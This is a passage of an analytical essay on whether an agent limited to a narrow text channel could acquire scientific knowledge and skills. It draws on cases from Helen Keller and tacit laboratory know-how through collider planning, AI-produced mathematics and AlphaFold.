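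Helen Keller's books contain knowledge that others can use, but it is hard to tell what she worked out herself from what she got from others. When she was 11, she wrote a story, "The Frost King", as a birthday present for the head of a school for the blind. Readers noticed that it closely resembled a published story by Margaret Canby. Somebody had apparently spelled Canby's story into Keller's hand years earlier, and she had forgotten it. Keller later wrote that she could not always tell her own thoughts from what she had read. Sighted authors make the same mistake, but they have more experiences of their own to compare with what they read.

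In "Hands", a chapter of *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985), the neurologist Oliver Sacks describes Madeleine, a patient who came to his hospital in 1980, at about 60. She had been blind from birth and had cerebral palsy. Her family had always done everything for her, and she had never used her hands, which she described as lumps of dough. She therefore couldn't read Braille, and had learned from talking books and from people who read to her. Sacks found her intelligent and exceptionally well read.

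The part of Madeleine's education that came from books probably required little information. If she listened to books for four hours a day over 50 years, at 160 words a minute, she heard about 700 million words. At five characters a word and one bit per character, that is about 440 megabytes, which would fit on a compact disc. This rough estimate leaves out tone of voice and everything else she heard and felt.

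In *Embedded or Embodied?*, his 1996 review of Dreyfus's work, the sociologist Harry Collins uses Madeleine's case against Dreyfus's view that understanding depends on bodily know-how. Collins accepts that a community's language depends on the bodies of its members. People have the concept of a chair, for example, because of the way their knees and backs bend. But he denies that each speaker needs a typical body to learn the language. Madeleine had never played tennis, but she could presumably talk about it, or about chairs, as sensibly as most people. Collins concludes that a minimal body is enough for someone immersed in a community that talks, perhaps little more than ears, a voice and the parts of the brain that deal with language.

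Dreyfus replies that Madeleine still has a body in every relevant sense. It has an inside and an outside, she has physical and emotional feelings, and other people can move her about. She therefore, he argues, shares enough of their life to empathise with them and understand what they tell her.

This seems right about Madeleine, who knew what hunger and warmth were before anyone read to her about them. Her case therefore can't show that a program with no body could learn a language in the same way. But it is a limited answer to Collins, who claims only that a minimal body is enough. If lying in bed and feeling hungry gives someone all the embodiment they need, very little of what Dreyfus wrote about skilled bodies applies to the individual. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much body counts as minimal.

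Collins concedes that a community's language depends on its members' bodies, and this may matter more to the argument about narrow interfaces than his dispute with Dreyfus. If he is right, somebody had to sit on chairs before Madeleine could learn about them by listening. A minimal body is enough for a person who joins such a community, but nothing in her case suggests that it would have been enough for the people who first developed the language and the knowledge.

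Madeleine's later progress resembles that of the kittens during their two days in the light. Sacks found that her hands could feel touch, temperature and pain perfectly well, but she could not recognise objects with them. He asked the nurses to leave her food slightly out of reach occasionally, and one day, hungry and impatient, she reached out and found a bagel. She soon began exploring everything around her and asked for clay, and within a year she was known locally as a sculptor. She had not learned to recognise things by touch in nearly 60 years of listening, but she learned quickly once she started to use her hands.

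### Finding out something new

Keller, Madeleine and the locked-in man show that a lot of existing knowledge can reach a person through a narrow channel, and that a person can express thoughts through a much narrower one. None of them was trying to discover a law of nature, so we can't judge from their cases how well they would have done at it.

Some people with restricted bodies have made discoveries. Stephen Hawking developed ALS at 21. By 1974, when he announced that black holes should give off radiation, he could no longer write out long equations, but he could still speak to people who were used to his voice. By the end of his life he selected words with a cheek muscle, at about one word a minute. His case is strong evidence that a person can do important theoretical work with severely limited output. But he had learned physics while he was healthy, and he reasoned from theories that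 other people had tested with instruments.

The biologist Geerat Vermeij went blind at the age of three and has studied shells with his fingers ever since. He found many shells that had broken and healed, and used these scars as evidence that crabs and other predators had driven the evolution of stronger shells. He made this discovery without sight, but hands are excellent for examining shells. He has also collected shells on beaches around the world and had assistants read the scientific literature to him.

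Hawking's input was wide while his output narrowed, and Vermeij lacks one sense but has full use of his hands. To support the argument, we would need an example of someone whose input and output are both narrow, and who finds out something about the physical world that nobody has told them or measured for them. There is no clear example, and there may never be one, because anyone so restricted depends on carers to stay alive, and the carers bring their own eyes, hands and knowledge.

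## Can the skill of building instruments be passed on in words?

An agent that could only send text might still hire people to build an accelerator. It would have to tell them how to make a chamber hold a vacuum, wind a magnet and get a signal out of a detector, and some of that may be impossible to put into words. When other laboratories wanted cyclotrons in the 1930s, they learned from Berkeley partly through people who travelled from there. Jackson Laslett went to Copenhagen to help, and Hugh Paxton went to Paris.

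Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, called knowledge of this kind *tacit*, and said that we can know more than we can tell. One of his examples is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to lean stays up by steering into a curve. For a lean of angle θ at speed v, with g for the acceleration due to gravity, the radius of that curve is:

r = v²/(g tan θ)

A cyclist travelling at 5 metres per second and leaning 5 degrees turns in a circle with a radius of 29 metres. At half that speed and the same lean, the radius is about 7 metres. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright.

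The sociologist Harry Collins, who used Madeleine's case against Dreyfus, separates knowledge that people could write down but haven't from knowledge that depends on the body. He puts cycling in the second group, because beginners fall over before they can apply the rule for balancing. On a small asteroid, where a bicycle would topple very slowly, a rider might have time to apply it. If so, the obstacle is how fast a person can apply the rule. A machine can do that faster, and engineers have built robots that ride bicycles.

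*Tacit knowledge and its antonyms* (2012) objects that Collins blurs the difference between a process and knowledge of it. A physicist who writes down the equation for balancing a bicycle has explained why it stays up, but perhaps not what the cyclist learned. This is a fair point about knowledge, but it matters less to an agent whose only goal is for the bicycle to be ridden.

### Copying a laser

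In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Gas at that pressure tends to carry current as a spark, which stops the laser from working, so the Canadians used pulses too short for a spark to form. Anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and later at five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain.

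Nobody Collins spoke to had made the laser work from written sources alone, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built the laser.

Some of this was ordinary secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory admitted that its articles showed it had built the laser but left out too much for a reader to copy it. In other cases nobody had thought to mention what mattered. In an interview, Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes what goes wrong for someone who works only from the circuit diagram. The capacitor is big and heavy, so the builder naturally stands it on the bench, which makes the lead to the top electrode too long. A longer lead has a higher inductance, L, and a voltage V can increase the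 current through it only at a rate of V/L, so the pulse builds up too slowly. A visitor to a working laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode.

Written information could also mislead. One laboratory received the equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that it had to machine them very accurately, which it found impossible. Meanwhile, another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one built a working laser with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins thinks the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

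It may still be possible to pass on the skill in words. "Keep the lead short" has 19 characters, or about 19 bits by Shannon's estimate, and anyone could say it over the telephone, but the difficulty was knowing that it needed to be said. Collins doesn't rule out that a laboratory could reinvent the laser without reading anything, and he admits that such a new device probably illustrated his thesis unusually well.

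### Measuring how long a crystal rings

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a skill that took much longer to spread. The *quality factor*, Q, of a crystal indicates how long it rings after someone sets it vibrating. If it vibrates f times a second, the time it takes for the vibration to shrink to half its size is:

t = (ln 2/π) × Q/f

For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had reported values of Q up to 400 million for sapphire. At the crystals' frequency of about 40,000 vibrations a second, a Q of 400 million means a ringing time of 37 minutes. Collins says that ringing times can be tens of years, apparently because he treats Q as a number of seconds. Sapphire looked promising for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, so Western laboratories wanted to repeat the measurement, but until 1999 none had measured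 a Q above about 50 million.

The experimenter hangs the crystal from a loop of thread in a vacuum, sets it ringing and uses a laser to watch the vibration die away. Energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the reading too low. In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow University spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They got no high reading on either visit. The Glasgow team then tried 20 arrangements on a piece of sapphire that Checkhov had left behind and measured a Q of only 20 million. When they asked him, he checked his notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had said. He returned in 1999 with another piece, and after 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, they measured a Q of more than 100 million.

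By then they had switched from piano wire to fine silk and shortened the thread. They had halved the two and a half hours they used to spend pumping out air before each run, which left time for more runs. They greased the silk with lard, or by running it behind an ear, and found that some people's skin worked better than others'. Their leader thought they had mainly learned patience. They used to accept a value after a morning of similar readings, whereas Checkhov would go on making tiny adjustments for days.

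Collins lists five kinds of knowledge that scientists pass to each other through personal contact. Several of the Glasgow details fit more than one kind.

| Kind | Why it doesn't get into print | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The experimenter keeps it back, or the journal has no room | How far to pump down for a trial run |
| Mismatched salience | Neither side realises that the other needs to hear it | The length of the thread |
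| Ostensive | People have to see it or feel it | How much care the clamp needs |
| Unrecognised | The experimenter doesn't know that it matters | Some properties of the thread |
| Uncognised | Nobody knows how they do it | None here; speaking grammatically is the usual example |

Collins put most of this into words, and anyone who read his article before starting would know much that the Glasgow team did not know in 1998. The Russians had even recommended pork fat in a book, but they could not say how much to use. A Glasgow physicist judged the amount by looking at the band of grease left on the crystal. A camera and some measured examples might replace that judgement, but nobody would set them up without knowing that grease mattered.

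The Russian visits may not have been essential. In July 1999, a month after the success in Glasgow, an Australian group reported briefly that it had independently repeated the result using tungsten wire. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014), an editorial that retells the story, calls the significance of knowledge passed on by direct contact "moot".

The visits also gave the Glasgow team a reason to persist through months of failure, because after a few days in Moscow they trusted the Russian results, although they had not seen a high reading. Another physicist told Collins that getting a helium-neon laser started takes so much patience that nobody would believe it could work unless they already knew it did. Knowing that it works is at most one bit of information, but it can determine whether anyone continues. Collins suggests that experimenters should publish how many attempts their first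 success took and how many they need now.

### Talking like a physicist

Collins's own career is good evidence that conversation can pass on a great deal of knowledge. He first interviewed gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, and between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s he spent more time with them than with his fellow sociologists. He could not do their calculations, contribute to their papers or help build their apparatus.

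*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a test that became public in 2006. A gravitational wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, and Collins and a second physicist in the field answered them. Nine other physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was by Collins. Seven could not tell which set was his, and two picked Collins as the real physicist.

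This was a small test, but Collins took a larger one in 2015, when he had largely stopped attending the physicists' meetings. Four specialists marked answers to eight new questions without knowing who had written them. Out of a possible 32 points, they gave three other specialists an average of 27 and Collins 25. Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department averaged 19, and two social scientists who knew his work averaged 17. When two social scientists from outside the field marked the answers, they could hardly tell who understood it, and every group scored between 17 and 20.

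Collins calls his fluency *interactional expertise*, as opposed to the *contributory expertise* of people who can do the work. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006) likewise reports that people well socialised in a specialist language cannot be told apart in conversation from those who also practise the specialty. Selinger and Mix object in *On interactional expertise* (2004) that he stretches the idea to put activists, journalists and some administrators on a par with one another, and that he misunderstands embodiment.

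Collins seems to be right about the narrower claim that an agent without laboratory skills can make sound technical judgements. He points out that peer reviewers and managers of technical projects are often in much the same position. Nobody tested whether he could hang up a crystal himself, however. An agent with his kind of expertise could probably help to direct a laboratory, but people with practical skills would have to do the work there.

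Collins also learned the language by talking to physicists, often over meals, which is a much richer channel than reading their papers. In 1996 Joe Weber, a pioneer of the field whose earlier claims other physicists had come to reject, published a paper claiming to link gravitational waves with bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it, because Weber had lost his credibility. The paper looks respectable to an outsider, and an agent that knew only the literature might have spent months on it.

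### Text advice at the bench

A language model can answer questions as they come up, which the articles on the TEA laser could not do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps beginners with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on a series of biology tasks. They received goals and safety training but no protocols, and could make as many attempts as they liked. Of the participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet.

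Four people in the language-model group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, even a fairly large effect would be hard to detect, so Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks in an unplanned analysis. It suggested that people with a model were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it. The models do seem to have helped people get further, since the language-model group had the higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

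Models helped more clearly with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), they raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies set different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but the results are consistent with the models' advice being more useful for answering questions than for working at a bench.

The laboratory trial measures what a model adds to reading online, which both groups could do, so it is not a clean test of whether words can teach a manual skill. Both groups could also watch videos, and both rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which fits the idea that people need to see some things done. In one task the models often recommended the wrong materials, and wrong instructions cannot pass on a skill. These models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may give better advice.

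Nine novices completed the sequence with nobody to show them how. They used standard equipment and could find plenty of material about the techniques online, whereas the British laser builders had a few incomplete articles. Still, the novices' success is hard to reconcile with the idea that laboratory skill can pass only between people in the same room.

### The first builder had no teacher

Every skill must have started with somebody who worked it out. The Canadians built the first TEA laser by trial and error, after people had assured them that the principle could not work. They found a better design partly by accident. They added wires to make the electric field less even, and the discharge improved, but not for the reasons they had in mind. One builder told Collins that he had four theories of how it worked, all contradicting each other. A British and a French laboratory built lasers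 of the improved type within six months of the Canadians.

This is a good reply to the claim that an agent without a teacher could never acquire such skills. The remaining objection is that the agent may need too many trials, and how many it needs depends on the kind of feedback it gets. Suppose success requires five choices, such as the thread, its length, the clamp, the grease and the air pressure, and each has ten plausible settings, only one of which is right. A builder who learns nothing until all five are right may need 100,000 trials. If each correct choice visibly improves the result, the builder can make the choices one at a time, in at most 50 trials. At an hour and a quarter per trial, roughly how long Checkhov spent pumping out air, 100,000 trials would take 14 years of work day and night, and 50 would take less than three days.

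The sapphire measurement is somewhere in between. Each leak of energy has its own quality factor, and they combine like this:

1/Q = 1/Q(crystal) + 1/Q(thread) + 1/Q(clamp) + …

Suppose the crystal's own value is 400 million, but the thread limits it to 20 million and the clamp to 200 million. The experimenter measures 17 million. Fixing the clamp raises that only to 19 million, which is easy to miss or put down to chance. If the experimenter fixes the thread first, the reading rises to 133 million, and fixing the clamp then triples it. Until someone finds the largest source of loss, fixing the others seems to make almost no difference, so it is understandable that the Glasgow team used to give up after a morning.

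Lasers gave worse feedback. One scientist told Collins that big lasers worked perhaps one day in five, unpredictably. If each day is independent, a builder would have to test a design for 14 days before a good one had less than a 5% chance of failing every day.

Intelligence can reduce the number of trials. A builder who calculated the inductance of the lead would know to keep it short without trying a long one. A teacher can also reduce the number, from 100,000 to 100 by settling three of the five choices.

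But the first people to build instruments already had experience. One of the laser builders compared his work to the "black art" of building radar transmitters, which suggests that older skills helped. The builders could also see and hear what happened when a trial failed. An agent working through an assistant would know only what the assistant reported, and skilled physicists in both of Collins's studies left out things that turned out to be crucial.

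### Building the skill into a machine

People don't have to pass on a skill that a machine can supply. Collins calls such machines "turnkey" methods, and in 2001 he thought the sapphire measurement was becoming turnkey. Two Canadian firms had already begun to manufacture the TEA laser when he was studying it, and a British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own. Hospitals now buy cyclotrons to make radioactive tracers, and their staff need to know how to run the machine but not how to design its magnet.

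Some laboratories also let people work remotely. Astronomers operate telescopes on other continents, and customers of "cloud laboratories" send instructions over the internet for automated instruments to carry out. AI systems already direct some automated laboratories. An agent with a text channel to such a laboratory would not have to explain to anyone how to measure out a liquid. It would still depend on technicians to load, clean and repair the equipment, and it could run only the kinds of experiment the equipment allowed.

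New kinds of experiment are harder to automate. Collins expects that as long as science develops, new experiments will go through a stage when nobody fully understands them, and engineers can't deliberately build in a precaution that nobody knows is necessary. Automatic records should help. If an automated version of the sapphire experiment gave a high reading, its log could include the length of the thread and the air pressure, even if nobody had thought they were important. But few engineers would have thought to record whose ear the thread had touched, and the log would contain only what somebody had decided to measure.

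## Where has more intelligence been enough, and where has it had to wait for experiments?

An agent that directs an automated laboratory still has to wait for each experiment to finish. The wait matters less if the agent can learn more by thinking. According to step 4 of the argument, it can learn a great deal this way, because intelligence is its main limit.

People who accept step 4 often use proteins as an example. Proteins are the molecules that carry out most functions in living cells, and companies will make one for anybody who sends them a DNA sequence. They think the only thing missing is a theory for choosing the right sequence. Because quantum mechanics determines how every protein behaves, they argue, a good enough reasoner should be able to work out that theory without doing experiments.

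Others think resources and experiments are the main constraint. Researchers keep asking for better laboratories, while bright graduate students are plentiful and cheap to hire. There are many times more physicists than in 1950, but fundamental physics doesn't seem to have sped up in proportion. Luck may also explain some of what looks like intelligence. If a hundred people each try a different approach and one works, people will say afterwards that whoever tried it was cleverer than the rest.

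The two sides mean different things by a bottleneck. Defenders of reason mean that some amount of intelligence, perhaps an enormous amount, would solve the problem with today's equipment. Sceptics mean that slightly more intelligence wouldn't help much. Both claims could be true of the same problem. If a professor would rather have a new microscope than another student, that is good evidence that slightly more intelligence wouldn't help much. It isn't good evidence about a mind far beyond any student's, because nobody can hire one. The defenders' claim is very hard to test, because whenever a clever agent fails, they can say that a cleverer one would have succeeded.

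Even a reasoner that knows quantum mechanics needs approximations to predict how a protein behaves. An exact description of just 100 particles with two states each can take 2^100 numbers, or about 10^30, and a protein has thousands of electrons. Researchers usually check whether an approximation is good enough by comparing it with a measurement.

### How much a little more intelligence is worth

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), rejects both extremes. He runs Anthropic, a company that develops AI models, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. He borrows the economists' idea of a marginal return, which is how much a task gains from a bit more of one ingredient while the others stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. For intelligence, he thinks five things could play the part of the planes:

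- The outside world has its own speed. Cells don't grow faster for a cleverer biologist, and many experiments can't start until an earlier one has finished.
- The necessary data may not exist.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints, such as laws and the rules for clinical trials.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

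Economists have a standard family of formulas for ingredients that depend on each other in this way. In one simple version, P is the physical capacity to do things, I is intelligence, and output is:

Y = 1 / (½ × 1/P + ½ × 1/I)

If P and I are both 1, output is 1. Making intelligence (I) a thousand times greater raises output only to 1.998, and no amount of intelligence can raise it past 2 while P stays at 1. Doubling P as well brings it to 3.99. Nobody knows whether research follows this formula, and the equal weights are only an illustration, but it shows how an ingredient can be essential even when adding more of it barely raises output.

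The ceiling moves if intelligence can increase P, and Amodei thinks it can over time. An AI might find a test-tube substitute for an animal experiment, or help to build a bigger accelerator. He expects the other factors to limit intelligence severely at first. Later, he expects AI to get around most of them, but never around physical laws. The disagreement is then mainly about how long this takes.

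A reader in a forum discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* objects that the essay seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the smartest people for five to ten years, and gives no reason why progress would stop there. Amodei says in a footnote that AI will probably help build better AI, but that decreasing returns will make this matter less than people imagine. In the formula, AI's lead over people matters only if the extra intelligence is used to raise P.

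His AI doesn't have a narrow interface either. He imagines millions of copies that think and act at 10 to 100 times human speed, have full use of the internet, and can control laboratory equipment or tell people which experiments to run. His optimism is therefore weak evidence of what an agent with a fixed interface could learn.

### Four reasons to wait

Several things can keep an agent waiting for an answer. Its channel may have too little bandwidth. Its actions may take time to produce observable results, a delay called *latency*. The experiment may cost more than anyone will pay. Or the data may be missing because nobody has made the measurement or has an instrument that can make it.

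The search for a melting point shows how these limits differ. Finding it to one part in a million takes 20 trials run one after another. If each trial takes a week, the search takes 20 weeks, and thinking faster between trials saves almost no time. If the agent can test 999 samples at once, the first batch divides the range into 1,000 parts and the second divides the right part into 1,000 again. The search then takes two weeks, but it uses 1,998 samples instead of 20.

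A faster channel would hardly help in either case, because the answers contain only about 20 bits altogether. If messages take a long time to arrive, the agent can send its search rule to a computer beside the furnace, which can then choose each temperature. The agent then waits for the channel once instead of 20 times, but each trial still takes a week.

### Theories without data

Amodei uses particle physics as his example of missing data. Physicists have many theories, but accelerators have produced too little data to choose between them. He is not sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

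The Higgs boson is a good example in support of his view. Theorists proposed its mechanism in 1964, and experimenters found the particle in 2012. More intelligence in 1964 might have produced a better collider design, but it couldn't have established that the boson exists, because the theory fit everything people had measured and could still have been wrong.

By CERN Courier's figures, the LHC's third run alone gave ATLAS and CMS about 4 × 10^16 proton collisions each, roughly 40 times as many as ATLAS used when it announced the Higgs boson. CERN lists more than 85 new hadrons among the collider's discoveries, but hadrons are particles made of quarks, so these are new combinations of known quarks. Searches for particles outside the Standard Model have so far produced only limits on how heavy or how rare such particles must be.

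These limits usually rule out part of a theory and leave the rest. Supersymmetry, for example, predicts a partner for every known kind of particle. Even its simplest general version has more than a hundred adjustable numbers, so if the LHC finds no partners up to a certain mass, a theorist can usually adjust the numbers to make the predicted partners heavier. A superintelligence could make these adjustments much faster, but physicists already have plenty of theories. They need a measurement whose result depends on which theory is true.

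Better reasoning can replace some data, and statistics gives a rough idea of how much. If a new particle adds s events to a background of b ordinary ones, physicists compare the excess with the typical random variation in the background:

significance = s/√b

Particle physicists usually claim a discovery when the significance, roughly s/√b for s signal events and b background events, reaches five. Six times as much data multiplies both s and b by six, so the significance of a real effect grows by √6, or about 2.4. An effect that stands at 2 today would reach about 4.9. An analysis that removed five-sixths of the background without losing any signal would raise the significance by the same factor without new data.

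Physicists have already made gains of this kind, and more may follow, since according to CERN Courier people will probably still be analysing the existing data well into the 2030s. A faster analyst could deliver those results sooner. However, some background events leave exactly the same traces in the detector as the signal, and no analysis can remove them. Analysis also cannot find a particle that is too heavy for the LHC to make.

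### Waiting for the next collider

The next large increase in data will come from an upgrade of the LHC. The collider is to restart in 2030, which Mike Lamont of CERN reported is about a year later than planned. The target, according to CERN Courier, is about six times the data collected so far. Physicists hope to measure how strongly the Higgs boson interacts with several other particles to within about one per cent. They also hope to see pairs of Higgs bosons for the first time, which would show how the boson interacts with itself.

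The detectors will also have to handle more than five billion collisions a second. CERN says that ATLAS and CMS will completely replace the systems that select which events to keep. Bandwidth therefore still limits the detectors, but removing that limit would not let the collider produce heavier particles.

For the period after that, CERN wants to build the Future Circular Collider, in a tunnel about 91 kilometres around. The first machine in it, FCC-ee, would collide electrons with their antiparticles, positrons, mainly to measure the Higgs boson and other known particles very precisely. CERN (2026) reports that its council chose FCC-ee in May as the preferred successor to the LHC but has not yet decided to build it. A later machine in the same tunnel could collide protons at much higher energies to look for heavy particles directly.

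These dates, most of them from CERN's online timeline, are provisional.

| Date | Plan |
|---|---|
| 2028 | Decision on whether to build FCC-ee |
| Early 2030s | Construction starts |
| 2038–2046 | Engineers install the machine |
| 2041 | The LHC reaches the end of its life |
| Late 2040s | FCC-ee starts |

The feasibility study began in 2021, so if the collider starts in 2048 the project will have taken 27 years. Even if the study's five years had consisted entirely of thinking that an AI could have done in an afternoon, the project would still have taken 22 years. An AI could save more time if it also found quicker ways to dig tunnels or wind magnets, which is what Amodei means when he says that intelligence might speed up construction.

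An experiment has to be funded before its latency matters. CERN Courier puts the construction cost of the proposed Future Circular Collider at 15.3 billion Swiss francs, including four detectors. Even after adjusting for inflation, this is hundreds of times what Lawrence raised for his 184-inch machine. Fabiola Gianotti, then CERN's director-general, said that the organisation could cover 65% of the cost from its existing budget, according to Scientific American, which leaves more than 5 billion francs to be raised.

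Her successor, Mark Thomson, is visiting European capitals to win support. Germany, CERN's largest contributor, has expressed doubts about the cost. Both points come from Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *CERN* (2026), a Greek report of a Financial Times interview.

The people who live above the tunnel also have a say. Boudoul, Vacavant and Sarazin (2026), in *Projet FCC du CERN*, describe a public debate that France held between June and October. In September, 80 local politicians from France and Switzerland asked for more openness and more time, mostly because of construction's effects on the environment. Lyon Capitale's *Haute-Savoie : fin du débat public sur le futur collisionneur du CERN* gives 3 December 2026 as the date for the debate commission's assessment.

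A cleverer idea can sometimes replace an expensive machine, as it did when Lawrence accelerated particles by using the same small voltage again and again. Some physicists think a smaller and cheaper linear collider could meet the scientific goals of FCC-ee. A superintelligence might find a far cheaper way to reach the energies that matter, but someone would still have to build the machine it designed before anyone had the data.

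AI has already helped with particle physics that needs no new data. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* mentions a collaboration on gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. GPT-5.2 proposed a formula that physicists can use to calculate how likely gluons are to scatter in certain ways. Another model then proved the formula, and the human authors checked it. Text was enough to find the formula because it follows from a theory that physicists already accept, but finding out whether that theory is true takes experiments.

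### Mathematics

Mathematics relies on deduction, so none of its questions require new data. If intelligence is the main limit in any field, it should be in mathematics, and a more capable AI should make rapid progress there through text alone.

More intelligence has been enough in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed with results on ten more long-standing problems. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and sorted them into 372 groups of related results.

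The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the company published the results it considered significant enough. The published results include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles, and a claimed answer to a question about operator algebras that has been open since the 1940s.

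If each group of results answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems it was given. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI left out results that it thought minor, or lower, because some of the proofs may be wrong. An average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes some exceptions to the usual procedure, including that people edited work on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the prime numbers, to make it more readable.

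Checking the proofs is slower than producing them. Some are available in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version, or around 156 if each group has one main result. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative told Retraction Watch, a website that follows corrections to research, that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification.

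Errors were found within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, which invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. It also revised 14 more, some to repair a proof and others to correct a statement or a citation. These 17 are 2.4% of the 722 manuscripts. The share with errors is probably higher, since a day is very little time to check that many.

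Lean gives an agent feedback in seconds or minutes, where a human referee may take months. This probably helps a lot, because the agent can try a step, see it fail and try another, all on a computer. But Lean only checks that a conclusion follows from its premises. People still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, and that nobody has proved it before.

People also have to understand a proof. In 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read one of the manuscripts because its problem had long interested him. He found the text so unclear that he would have rejected it immediately if a journal had sent it to him. Lee also asked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the more famous claims, and it called the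 result a serious hallucination. The model's answer is weak evidence, since a weaker model may fail to follow a correct proof. But the colleague's difficulty suggests that a correct proof can still add little to what people know if they can't understand it.

OpenAI chose which results to publish, so those results can't show how often a model succeeds on problems someone else has picked. Epoch AI, a research institute, used a fixed list of 68 open problems by Erdős and gave each model the same limited budget. The best model solved two, or about 3%. Different models and budgets probably explain part of the gap between 3% and 9%, and Epoch AI's problems may also have been harder.

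To solve the other 66 Erdős problems, the models needed better reasoning or more computing time, not better instruments or a faster channel. In mathematics, then, intelligence and the cost of computing limit the search for proofs, and human attention increasingly limits what people can do with them.

The hardest problems can take a lot of computing. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations that describe fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and that formalising and checking it took another 17.

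Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, mathematicians who had worked on the same problem, say that OpenAI spent about 15 million dollars on computing to solve it. That is about a thousandth of the cost of the next collider. The two also accuse the company of having had access to their data and using their ideas, which it denies. If the accusation were true, the solution would be weaker evidence of what the model could do alone, because a good hint can eliminate most of a search.

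Even a correct solution is only about the equations, which treat water as a continuous substance. Finding out where real water departs from them would still require measurements.

### Proteins and the archive behind them

People who cite protein folding as a problem that pure reason could solve were partly right. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, and biologists had wanted for decades to predict the shape from the chain. One way to measure the shape was to grow a crystal of the protein and shine X-rays through it, which might take months or years. In 2020 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a program that predicted many shapes about as accurately as a laboratory could measure them. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

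But AlphaFold relied on experimental data rather than deriving the shapes from quantum mechanics. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured and put in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which had opened in 1971 with seven. AlphaFold also used the sequences of huge numbers of related proteins, which other laboratories had collected.

The limit on predicting shapes therefore changed over time. In 1971 the data were missing, and probably no reasoner could have learned the pattern from seven examples. By 2020 anybody could download the archive and many groups had tried to use it, so the main thing missing was a better method. Whether intelligence or experiments seems to be the bottleneck depends on which period is considered.

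Bandwidth was never much of a problem. A typical protein might have 300 links in its chain, with about eight atoms in each if we leave out hydrogen. Giving three coordinates for every atom, at 17 bits each, takes:

300 × 8 × 3 × 17 = 122,400 bits

This comes to about 21 billion bits, or 2.6 gigabytes, for 170,000 proteins. An old dial-up modem could deliver that in less than five days, although laboratories needed half a century to measure it. An agent that received only ten bits per second would need 66 years, so its narrow interface would also have been a serious obstacle.

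Knowing a protein's shape is also far from enough to know what it does in a living cell. Amodei, who used to measure proteins himself, says that biologists lack clear data more than they lack data in general. A measurement may show that a protein is present without showing which cells it came from, which part of the cell it was in, or what stage the cell had reached. If the instrument didn't record these details, more reasoning can't recover them, and biologists need a better instrument.

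### Could biologists have thought of it sooner?

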